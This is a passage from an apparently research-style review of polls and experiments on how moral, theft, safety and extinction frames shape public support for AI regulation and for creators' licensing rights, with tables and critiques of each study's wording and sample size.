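Finally, participants played a game for real money with someone who held the opposite opinion. Each player picked one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both picked the same one. Choosing a policy closer to the opponent's side left the opponent a larger share of the payoff, and that share was the measure of compromise.

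Support for the uncompromising candidate was 0.22 standard deviations higher among readers of the moral text than in the control group, and 0.16 higher than among readers of the non-moral text. Readers of the moral text also gave up less in the game than the control group did, by 0.16 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical reader of the moral text was less accommodating than about 56% of the control group, which is a small difference. Not all the comparisons came out as predicted. The moral text did not reduce support for the candidate who was willing to compromise, and the non-moral text did not make anyone more generous in the game. Several of the positive results would also have failed a slightly stricter statistical test. The evidence for moralisation, which appeared in three samples, is much firmer than the evidence on compromise.

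Emotion probably explains the hardening. Readers of the moral text reported more anger and disgust than the control group, and people who felt more disgust held their view with more moral conviction. Anger was linked to conviction in only one of the two experiments that measured it. People who felt more fear were no more morally convinced, which matters for efforts to warn the public about extinction.

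None of these texts accused anyone of stealing. The theft frame shares the moral texts' appeal to right and wrong, and it also names a victim, a wrongdoer and a wrong that most people learned about as children. It will probably persuade people and also make them less willing to compromise. That could be a problem for writers' groups, because a licensing law requires compromise on how much companies pay, whether authors must opt in or may only opt out, and what happens to models that companies have already trained. Someone who sees AI training as theft may reject a modest fee as a bribe.

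But inflexible supporters may be an advantage for a group that wants an outright ban on unlicensed training, a point Kodapanakkal and colleagues make about moral persuasion in general. People with a moral conviction about an issue are more likely to vote and take part in collective action. An economic case for licensing should leave supporters more flexible. However, the cost arguments in these experiments were about what the technology costs its users, and a novelist's lost income might anger readers when an overpriced algorithm would not.

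### Hearing both sides, and forgetting

The experiments on moral arguments presented one argument at a time, and Amsalem and Zoizner found smaller effects where frames competed. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave adults and students different mixtures of arguments about limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the effects of frames but did not remove them. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people met it, so a strong argument heard once could influence opinion as much as a weaker one heard several times.

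Their *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) examines how timing changes the effect of opposing arguments. When people heard the arguments together, the effects cancelled out. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought the subject through as they went along tended instead to stay with the argument they had heard first.

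Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of the public supports a licensing law, that the theft message adds 5 points, and that the reply that AI learns from books as people do takes away 5. If people hear both on the same evening, support stays at 60%. If they hear the theft message three weeks before the reply, and four-fifths of its effect has faded by then, support is 60 + 1 − 5 = 56%. Writers who made their case first and then stopped would have done worse than if they had waited for the companies to speak and answered immediately.

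Effects fade at quite different speeds. In experiments that Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby published in 2018, people who read a newspaper opinion piece were still about half a point closer to its author's view on a seven-point scale a month later. Feinberg and Willer cite a study by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty in which morally reframed appeals made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effects lasted 14 weeks. The effect of a full article that gives reasons probably lasts longer than that of a slogan, because readers take away facts as well as an emphasis.

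Moralisation may slow the fading further. People who read Kodapanakkal and colleagues' moral text also became more certain of their view and thought it more important, and views held that way are generally harder to change. If the same applies to AI, the theft frame's effect should last longer than that of an economic argument that initially persuades as many people, and it should be less vulnerable to the reply that AI merely learns. This remains a guess, because none of the experiments described here tested a moralised opinion against a counter-frame weeks later.

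### Predictions for the four frames

Moral reframing and parallel persuasion lead to different predictions about how the parties will respond. If Coppock is right, each frame should move Democrats and Republicans by similar small amounts, with somewhat more movement where a party's support starts lower. The table shows where the parties should differ if matching an audience's values matters, and how much each frame is likely to harden opinion.

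The entry for the existential frame also reflects a result Feinberg and Willer reported in 2011, that dire messages reduced belief in global warming. Both of their later environmental texts ended with what people could do to help.

| Frame | Moral appeal | Who should move more if matching matters | Likely hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Fairness | Conservatives if the argument is about paying for what one uses, liberals if it is about exploitation | Strong, since it invites anger at a wrongdoer |
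| Safety | Care and protection | Liberals, though less clearly when the stress falls on protection and not compassion | Moderate to strong, as with the harm texts on surveillance and hiring |
| Sovereignty | Loyalty to the nation | Conservatives, for or against regulation depending on how the speaker uses it | Unknown, since Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested no loyalty argument |
| Existential | Care, and fear | Neither clearly, with a risk of disbelief if the speaker offers no remedy | Weak if it works through fear, stronger if it blames companies for recklessness |

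## Opinion polls on AI regulation and creators' rights

Each party's initial level of support matters if a frame moves a party most where its support starts low. Polls from 2026 show that level fairly clearly for AI regulation in general, but less clearly for requiring AI companies to get permission to train on people's work. Opposition to unrestricted training ranges from 44% to 90%, depending on whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question.

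### The American baseline

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of one survey, each of about 1,300 adults, with 1,241 people answering both. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, ran the survey itself. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters from commercial online panels. The institute also ran its own poll, but it works closely with campaigners. In its *New Polling*, which covers a January survey, an executive of the advocacy group AI Policy Network used the results to call for "AI legislation now". Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not name a funder. Navigator produces polls and message advice for progressive groups.

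| Pollster and date (2026) | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul | Same question | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory safety standards, not "no regulation" | 78% | 82% | – | 77% |
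| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |

Every party group has a majority for more regulation in every row, although Annenberg interviewed only 157 independents in the summer, so their 61% could be off by about 10 points. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 22 points in Annenberg's summer wave, 13 in Navigator's poll and 5 in the AI Policy Institute's. The gaps probably differ partly because the questions do. People asked whether the government has done too little are also judging the government, and Democrats have an extra reason to say yes with a Republican in the White House. The AI Policy Institute had people choose between mandatory standards and no regulation at all, and few people in either party want no regulation. Its 5-point gap is also well within the margin of error, since only about 340 Republicans took part.

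Support may be rising slowly. Navigator's 66% is six points higher than in December 2025. Annenberg's increase from 65% to 68% could be chance, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, which is too much to be chance. The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress also rose from 7% to 21% between December and October, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

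In AP-NORC's autumn poll, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). This view does not by itself show support for regulation, but most adults in the poll also wanted the government to act, as noted earlier.

### Britain and the Diffusion survey

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports that 65% of UK adults think AI is moving too fast. Asked to choose between two statements, 85% preferred strong laws that force companies to make AI safe, and 10% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly.

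Diffusion, a research organisation headed by Daniel Stone, who also wrote the study of AI metaphors, published the report in June 2026. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults online between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The sample included extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters in closely fought constituencies, and Diffusion weighted the results to match the adult population. It gave no weight to people who declined to state their ethnicity or education, which left 2,774 respondents. The published margin of error is 2.7 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 1,300.

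Stone writes that philanthropy paid for the work and that no funder influenced what it examined or found. Diffusion's summary page, *UK AI Compass*, lists the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as a partner in the survey. Minderoo has an interest in the subject and hosts Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), a report on Australian opinion that covers the creative industries.

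Respondents read six pairs of opposing statements and chose the one in each pair closer to their view. Stone used pairs because people tend to agree with any single statement a pollster shows them.

| Issue | Protective statement | Chose it (strongly) | Opposing statement | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems | 78% (44%) | Trust leading companies to manage safety voluntarily | 10% |
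| Copyright | Restrict training on copyrighted or public data unless creators give permission and receive payment | 70% (36%) | Lawful access is necessary to keep the UK competitive | 17% |
| US technology | Relying on it makes the UK too dependent on foreign powers | 69% (31%) | Relying on it keeps the UK at the cutting edge | 15% |
| Children | Restrict or ban AI tools for them | 67% (31%) | Let them use AI tools to prepare for a digital world | 23% |
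| Digital identity | No national scheme, because officials and companies could track people | 51% (30%) | Make it easier to prove identity online | 35% |
| Health records | Do not share them with private companies, even anonymised | 48% (27%) | Let the health service share anonymised data for research | 41% |

The web version, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, recommends that politicians avoid copyright exemptions for AI companies. Stone justifies this by calling copyright protection "the single most widely supported policy in the study". But in the table, powers over risky systems lead copyright restrictions by 8 points, both overall and among people with a strong preference. Stone seems to have merged this result with that of Diffusion's dial test of five messages, in which copyright came first.

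The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the arguments either, because each one depends on how attractive the opposing statement was. "Trust companies to manage safety voluntarily" is probably easier to reject than "keep the UK competitive". Another problem is that the protective statements on oversight and copyright propose policies, while the one on American technology only describes a problem. People who agree that Britain is too dependent may disagree about every remedy.

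Another problem is that the copyright statement combines permission with payment, so people who want a right to refuse had to choose the same answer as people who would accept a fee. The artists whom Lovato and colleagues surveyed were split on this issue, and the 70% figure cannot show how the public divides.

The same questionnaire included a comparison of wordings that named foreign rivals and a question about the power of billionaires.

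### Polls on consent and credit

The highest figure for opposition to unrestricted training comes from a small academic survey. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, questioned 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI). Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train models without consent and 4% supported it. Among practitioners, 64% opposed it and 31% supported it.

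Loakman and Lin discuss this as a result about copyrighted material, but their question asked about "publicly available data", with social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples, and did not mention copyright. A respondent who pictured a company collecting their own holiday photos would have said no because of privacy rather than copyright.

The sample was also far from representative. Loakman and Lin found participants through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people answer one another's surveys, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology. Only 10% of the public group expected AI to be good for society in the long run, compared with 17% in a Pew survey of American adults that Loakman and Lin cite. So the 90% is probably too high for the general population. The difference between the two groups is more informative, because the researchers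 recruited both the same way and asked them the same question. Loakman and Lin note that practitioners have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data may help their careers.

Opposition was much milder in a May 2024 YouGov poll of 12,876 American adults. YouGov asked whether AI companies should be allowed to train on the open internet, and told respondents that this includes large amounts of copyrighted data. Only 44% said no, 20% said yes, and 36% took neither side. Republicans were slightly more opposed (48% to 21%) than Democrats (43% to 24%).

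In the same poll, 28% believed that AI companies rarely or never have permission to use the material, 22% believed that they usually or always do, and the other half chose neither answer. The theft claim depends on whether companies have permission, so in 2024 a campaigner could still have changed minds just by informing people about this. Opinion may well have firmed since, which would explain some of the gap between YouGov's 44% and Diffusion's 70%.

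Credit was popular even then. In February 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 10,133 American adults whether programs such as ChatGPT should have to credit the sources they rely on. Overall 54% said yes, 14% said no, and about a third were unsure. Pew then described particular outputs:

| What the program produces | Should have to credit sources |
|---|---|
| Text that matches a journalist's nearly word for word | 75% |
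| Images or text in the style of a living artist or author | 67% |
| Text in the style of a famous author who died long ago | 65% |
| Information that many news organisations reported | 61% |
| A summary of facts about the US population | 60% |

If people wanted credit mainly because they saw a work as someone's property, support for it should be much lower for population statistics, which belong to nobody, than for the journalist's sentences. It is only 15 points lower. Many respondents may want to know where an answer came from so that they can check it. This complicates Mandel and colleagues' finding that people dislike plagiarism, because respondents who want credit in these polls may not be asking for justice for creators.

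### Polls that interested parties paid for

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of groups representing musicians, actors, writers and other creative workers, has commissioned polls before and after a year in which copyright became a political issue. For one of them, Global Strategy Group and North Star Opinion Research surveyed people who had voted for Donald Trump in July 2025. According to HotAir's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025), 87% agreed that developers should get permission from writers and artists before using their work to train for-profit models, and that "effective guardrails" should protect people from exploitation.

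The result is useful evidence that the claim does not repel Republicans. But "for-profit" and "exploited" are words from the theft frame, and respondents only had to agree with them. YouGov's poll used neither word and found that 48% of Republicans opposed training. The wording probably accounts for a good part of the 39-point difference, but it cannot account for all of it, because the two polls sampled slightly different groups more than a year apart.

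The coalition's second poll came out in March 2026. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that support for copyright protection and for limits on AI was among the most bipartisan positions tested, and that both were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The coalition called AI and copyright a "vote-moving issue", but what respondents say would affect their vote is weak evidence for that, since few people in other polls put AI at the top of their concerns.

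Companies have an interest too. Advanced Television quotes Matthew Sinclair, head of the London office of the technology industry group CCIA, as saying that the British public supports AI training on publicly available online content. Diffusion's respondents rejected a similar idea by 70% to 17%. Sinclair links the public's support to its growing use of AI services, but people can use chatbots daily and still want the makers to pay for training material.

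A British government consultation produced the most lopsided results. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* reports that 88% of those who answered through the online service wanted companies to have a licence in every case, while 7% wanted no change to the law. Respondents chose to take part, but some newspapers and websites treated the results as a poll. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* described the 3% who backed the government's preferred plan as a share of "public respondents". More than 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses to the consultation followed template letters. The 88% shows that creators and their supporters organised well, but it isn't a reliable measure of other people's views.

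### How wording changes the answers

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The lowest figure was for government testing of the most capable models for national-security risks, and the highest was for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Support was higher, at 82% to 86%, on three further questions about keeping AI under control, in which people agreed or disagreed with a single statement. The highest of these figures was for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but the question gave no details of how the switch would work, who would control it or what it would cost.

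The institute's questions on data centres show most clearly how the alternative offered affects support for a ban. When respondents chose between a local ban on data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was allowing them with safety rules, 38% chose the identically worded ban.

This 19-point drop reflects the different options offered, not persuasion. A voter who likes regulated data centres best, a ban second and unregulated data centres least would pick the ban in the first question and reject it in the second without changing any opinion. Someone who saw only the 57% would conclude that the public wants a ban, while someone who saw only the second result would conclude that it does not.

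Support for AI regulation can be much lower when a poll question mentions a drawback. In March, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation, by 48% to 42%. The AI Policy Institute found a much wider margin, 78% to 8%, but the two polls differ in their samples, the word "strict" and the mention of China, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap.

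Pollsters and their readers sometimes change the meaning of a poll result after the fact. Greenberg reports in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK residents and found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023. Stone presents the same two numbers as support for AI regulation. Comfort and support usually go together, but a person can feel reassured by a law and still think it would cost too much.

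### Why support does not identify the argument

The 70% who chose copyright restrictions in the Diffusion survey may have had different reasons. Some may think that AI companies stole from writers. Others may want to protect British jobs or their own photographs, or may distrust large technology firms on any subject. Some may choose the stricter option whenever the question is about AI. This last group could be large, because 69% of the sample were more concerned than excited about AI and the protective statement led in all six pairs, including those unrelated to creators.

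Asking people whether they consider AI training to be theft would not show whether that belief affects their support for regulation. If those who say yes also support licensing, the belief may have led to the support, the support may have led to the belief, or a general dislike of AI companies may have led to both. Pollsters also cannot rely on people's own explanations, since people may pick a reason after picking a side.

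Some poll questions include an argument for regulation. The AI Policy Institute described the mandatory standards in its poll as guarding against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control, so the 78% who chose them had just read a safety argument and an existential one. Without a group that answered the same question with those words removed, we cannot tell how much of that support the wording added.

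## Controlled experiments on single arguments about AI

Experiments can separate an argument's effect from existing support. Researchers have tested artists' complaints about image generators, warnings of extinction, AI's use of electricity, and lists of everyday benefits and risks. Nobody seems to have tested whether the claim that AI companies stole people's work changes support for regulation. The closest experiment dates from December 2022.

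### Four tweets about AI art

Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 American adults. A control group of 211 people saw no message. Everyone else saw a screenshot of one real tweet, with about 200 people per tweet:

- **Real art.** Suhail Doshi, founder of the image-generating company Playground AI, posted two AI images, called such work "real art" and described spending about an hour and a half refining them.
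- **Artists' concern.** The artist R. J. Palmer posted four images from a new generator that seemed able to produce work indistinguishable from a human's, and was "extremely concerned".
- **Artists' outrage.** CNN posted a headline about artists who had discovered that AI developers had trained on their work and were now "furious".
- **Both sides.** The New York Times reported that an AI-made picture had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Artists accused the winner of more or less cheating, and the winner replied that he had broken no rules.

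Everyone then read that image generators use existing pictures from the internet, and answered five questions on scales from 0 to 4. Three answers formed an index of support for AI art, covering whether people backed developing generators, whether the output can be real art, and whether it should be allowed to compete against human art. The other two formed an index of negative beliefs, that generators will steal artists' styles and take their jobs.

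| Tweet | Support for AI art, compared with the control group | Belief that generators steal styles and take jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Real art | +0.23 | No reliable difference |
| Artists' concern | −0.28 | +0.18 (p = 0.08) |
| Artists' outrage | −0.16 (p = 0.07) | No reliable difference |
| Both sides | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The figures with p-values in the table are only suggestive. A p-value of 0.08 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 8 times in 100 if the tweet had no effect. The other two figures are statistically reliable. Palmer's tweet lowered support by 7% of the length of the scale, which is a fair amount for a couple of sentences and some pictures.

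The CNN tweet comes closest to the theft frame, since it is about people who learned only afterwards that developers had used their work. It did not measurably change the belief that generators steal, but this is weak evidence against the theft frame. With groups of 200, the margin of error on this index is about 0.2 points, so the experiment could have missed a 0.1-point increase. The experiment also can't show whether outrage is a weaker appeal than concern, because the two tweets' effects on support differ by 0.12 points, well within the margin.

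Real tweets make the experiment lifelike, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of an argument. Palmer's tweet had four impressive pictures and an artist's name, while CNN's had one picture and a news organisation's name. People who saw Palmer's tweet were 0.51 points less supportive of AI art than those who saw Doshi's, and 0.32 points more inclined to believe the accusations. The published text reverses the second comparison, but the results against the control group contradict that version. The pictures could explain some of these differences.

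The experiment has further weaknesses as a test of the theft frame. CNN's headline did not use the word "theft". The word "steal" appeared in a question that everyone answered, including the control group. Of all respondents, 47% agreed with it and 21% disagreed. Brewer and colleagues also did not ask about regulation.

However, support for AI art and belief in its harms were almost unrelated across the sample, with a correlation of −0.05. People who thought that generators would steal styles and take jobs liked AI art about as much as people who did not. Convincing people that AI companies take from artists may therefore do little to turn them against the technology. It could still persuade them to vote for a licensing law, since a person can enjoy the pictures and want the artists paid.

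The survey ran from 8 to 18 December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few people had used a chatbot or an image generator. Opinions on unfamiliar subjects usually change easily, so the same tweets might have less effect today. They might instead have more, because lawsuits and a $1.5 billion settlement have made the complaint familiar and more believable. Brewer and colleagues found no sign that the tweets affected liberals and conservatives differently, but groups of 200 are far too small to rule out a difference.

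### The missing test of the theft argument

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read that AI training is theft and then measured their support for AI regulation. Other arguments about AI have been tested in large trials. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three American experiments with 7,867 adults, run in 2022 and 2023, that measured, among other outcomes, support for policies to prevent harm from AI. All of the messages tested concerned bias in AI systems. The British dial test by Diffusion included a copyright message but recorded only how people rated it.

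In one of its smaller exercises, the FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people the same questions before and after showing them one of five short definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in data. The two most effective definitions, one of which added that AI lacks human awareness, made people less inclined to treat AI as conscious. One reply to the theft argument is that AI learns from books as people do, which depends on comparing software to a reader. A plain definition might therefore weaken that reply without any mention of stealing, though this is a guess. Every participant read a definition, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

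A proper test of the theft argument would need at least four groups. The control group would read nothing. The second group would read that companies trained their systems on copied books without asking or paying. The third would read the same facts with the word "stole", and the fourth would read the "stole" version followed by the companies' reply. All participants would then say whether they support a licensing law, a disclosure rule and mandatory safety testing. Comparing the groups would show the separate effects of the facts and the accusation, how much of either effect remains after the reply, and whether anger about copying also increases support for rules unrelated to it.

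Such a trial would have to be large. A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change from a share p₁ to a share p₂:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the facts alone raise support for licensing from 60% to 65%, the formula gives about 1,470 people per group. If the word "stole" adds another two points, taking support to 67%, the experimenter needs about 8,800 people in each of the two groups that differ by that word. A writers' group that only wants to know whether its message works could run the smaller trial. With 200 people per group, as Brewer and colleagues had, an experimenter could reliably detect only a jump of about 13 points or more.

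### Warnings about extinction

Experimenters have studied the extinction argument more, partly because advocates of stricter rules disagree about it. Some say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked pornography, and that this suits AI companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three 2024 experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

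Each treated participant saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed those ratings compared with the control group. The first two figures given earlier come from the February experiment and the other two from the May experiment.

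| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers adjusted their p-values upwards. After the adjustment, only the +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 results remain statistically significant. The −0.42 result, the only one that looks like distraction, narrowly missed the threshold (adjusted p = 0.051) and disappeared when the researchers repeated the question with a larger sample.

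Extinction warnings raise fear of extinction without making people dismiss present harms. If anything, they seem to make AI look slightly more dangerous overall. People in every group still rated existential harm as less likely than present harm.

This may not answer the critics, because participants rated each risk on its own scale and could rate them all highly. The critics' complaint is largely about who gets the limited space in legislative hearings and on front pages, which separate ratings can't measure. The experiments also provide little evidence about support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked about a petition for responsible AI in the February experiment and about support for AI policies in May, but the main text of their article gives results only for the risk ratings.

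A smaller experiment with 1,200 Americans did report results on regulation. A master's student wrote three articles explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One described only the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a less drastic proposal, a federal agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. The hopeful article raised it slightly more than the others, but the differences among the three could easily be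 due to chance.

The student's explanation is that readers found the hopeful article more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work. This fits Feinberg and Willer's earlier result about dire warnings and disbelief, though here the frightening article was less believable but still the most alarming, and it did not backfire. The explanation is less certain than the main results because the student randomised the articles but not the emotions. People who felt more fear also supported the agency more, but they may have been more worried about AI to begin with. Each emotion also had only one article, so some other feature of the writing might account for the differences. The student concedes having tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

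Campaigners can draw fairly modest lessons from this. A warning about extinction can raise support for an agency whether or not the warning terrifies people, and terror seems to help most with the most drastic request, a pause.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, each of whom read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. The study measured concern rather than support for a law. Even so, the finding favours arguments that can describe a particular victim, such as a novelist who finds her own book in a training set, over arguments about extinction, which has no individual victim.

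### Large changes in belief, small changes in policy

Experiments that measure both beliefs about AI and support for specific rules show much larger changes in the beliefs. The clearest example is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an online experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if governments adopted supporting policies. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group saw the claim credited to a scientist, and half to a news article. The control group read nothing.

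People then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5 on whether AI will be good or bad for the environment. The negative text lowered this by 29.4 points, and the positive text raised it by 20.5. The control group averaged 41.7 on whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2.

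The positive text had no statistically reliable effect on support for regulation. The negative text did (p = 0.027) on the test the researchers had chosen beforehand, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. On the more usual test, which counts changes in both directions, the p-value would be about 0.054. Who the message came from made little difference.

In May 2024 other researchers ran a similar experiment covering a wider range of topics. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The other participants read the definition and then a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version predicted better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other predicted the opposite on the same topics, including students who never learn to write. On scales from 1 to 7, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's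 effects by 0.80 points and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 and did not reduce support for regulation.

To compare the two experiments, the table expresses each change as a share of the length of its scale.

| Text | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses as much electricity as a country | −14.7% | +2.7% |
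| AI will save energy | +10.3% | −2.1% (not reliable) |
| AI's everyday risks | −13.3% | +3.5% |
| AI's everyday benefits | +6.7% | None detected |

Support for regulation was already high, which explains part of the gap. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the control group's average on regulation was 71% of the way up the scale, leaving 58 points of room. The negative text raised support by 9% of that room. Beliefs about the environment had about 108 points of room to become more negative, and the text moved them by 27% of it. Support for regulation therefore moved less even relative to the room it had.

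Another likely reason is that people's views on regulation depend on things the text never mentioned, such as whether they trust the government to regulate anything well. Direct experience may not change such views either. Researchers hired more than 1,500 Americans for paid online tasks and randomly assigned each of them a human or an algorithm as a boss. They found no evidence that having the algorithm changed support for using AI in public policy.

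An argument changes support for a policy more when it is about that policy. The positive energy text, which described efficient buildings, raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, well over twice the change any of the texts made in support for regulation. The theft argument is about permission and payment, so it might likewise raise support for a licensing law more than an argument about electricity raises support for "stricter regulation".

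Negative messages also had more effect than positive ones on opinions about subjects they did not discuss. The electricity text lowered people's expectations of what AI will do to humanity by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no reliable effect on these expectations. The mock article about risks slightly reduced trust in science. If the theft argument has similar effects, it may lower people's opinion of AI in matters unrelated to writers or artists.

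The mock-article experiment has a flaw that could distort its results in either direction. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article, so its impatient members stayed in. That may be why the control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other groups with 829 and 877. If patient and impatient readers already differ in their views on AI, that difference is part of the measured effect. The articles also bundled several arguments, so nobody can tell which one caused the effect.

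Length seems to matter too. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) paired pictures with single sentences, which are closer in length to a campaign slogan than to a 400-word article, and found much smaller changes. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no argument, 59% among those who read a sentence on how AI could improve lives, and 55% among those who read a sentence that ended with the possible end of humanity.

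### Choosing between kinds of regulation

All the experiments so far changed what people read and then asked for an opinion. In their seven-country conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg changed the policy instead. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features, which a computer set at random:

- its purpose, either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation
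- its author, either government authorities or technology firms
- its reach, either national or international.

Each respondent chose between two proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a balanced summary of benefits and risks.

The 12-point lead for safety over innovation, about 56% against 44%, understates the preference. In about 43% of comparisons both proposals happened to have the same purpose, so the purpose could not affect the choice. Taking these out, respondents chose safety over innovation roughly six times in ten:

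0.50 + (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

The other two preferences, for government over firms and for international over national rules, were much weaker, with gaps of about 3 points each. By comparison, respondents chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time. The researchers randomised the features in both positions, so this habit does not bias the results, but it suggests that many people were not weighing the options very carefully. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger.

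The averages conceal some large differences between countries. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China it was too small to separate from chance. Britons, Germans, Americans and Chinese respondents preferred government to firms, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference on that question, so an American campaigner should not expect the word "international" to help. (Experiments that name a foreign rival approach the same subject more directly.)

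Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to prefer government authority more strongly than people on the right did, but found no such difference. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect their own lives, had a stronger preference for safety. Yet in the experiments on energy and everyday risks, a text that made AI look much worse barely increased support for regulation. Worried people may already agree that AI needs rules, so that worry changes only which rules they want. A frightening message would then affect their choice between safety and innovation but barely change their support for regulation in general. No one has yet tested this by showing people a warning before a conjoint experiment. Alternatively, cautious people may both see AI as risky and like safety rules, in which case changing how risky they think AI is would not change their support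 for those rules.

The conjoint experiment compares features of a policy, not the arguments for them. The two are hard to separate, however, because "people's safety against AI harms" is already a short version of the safety frame. A proposal labelled "stricter testing requirements for developers" might have attracted less support, even though it could describe the same law.

None of the three features concerned consent or payment. A fourth feature, whether companies must license the work they train on or only disclose it, would show how much safety people would give up to get creators paid. To test whether calling the training theft changes how much they would give up, the experimenter would also have to show that accusation to a random half of respondents before they chose.

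## Tests that compare several messages

No experiment has yet isolated the theft argument, but several organisations have compared messages to find out which ones campaigners should use. Results from five such projects have been published since November 2025. Diffusion's British dial test is the only one that clearly included a message about creators, and listeners rated that message highest of the five messages tested. The existential argument ranked last or close to last in every test that included it. Most of the tests measured what people thought of the messages themselves, and most of the messages combined several arguments, so the rankings are weaker evidence about the theft argument than they first appear.

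### Five messages on a dial

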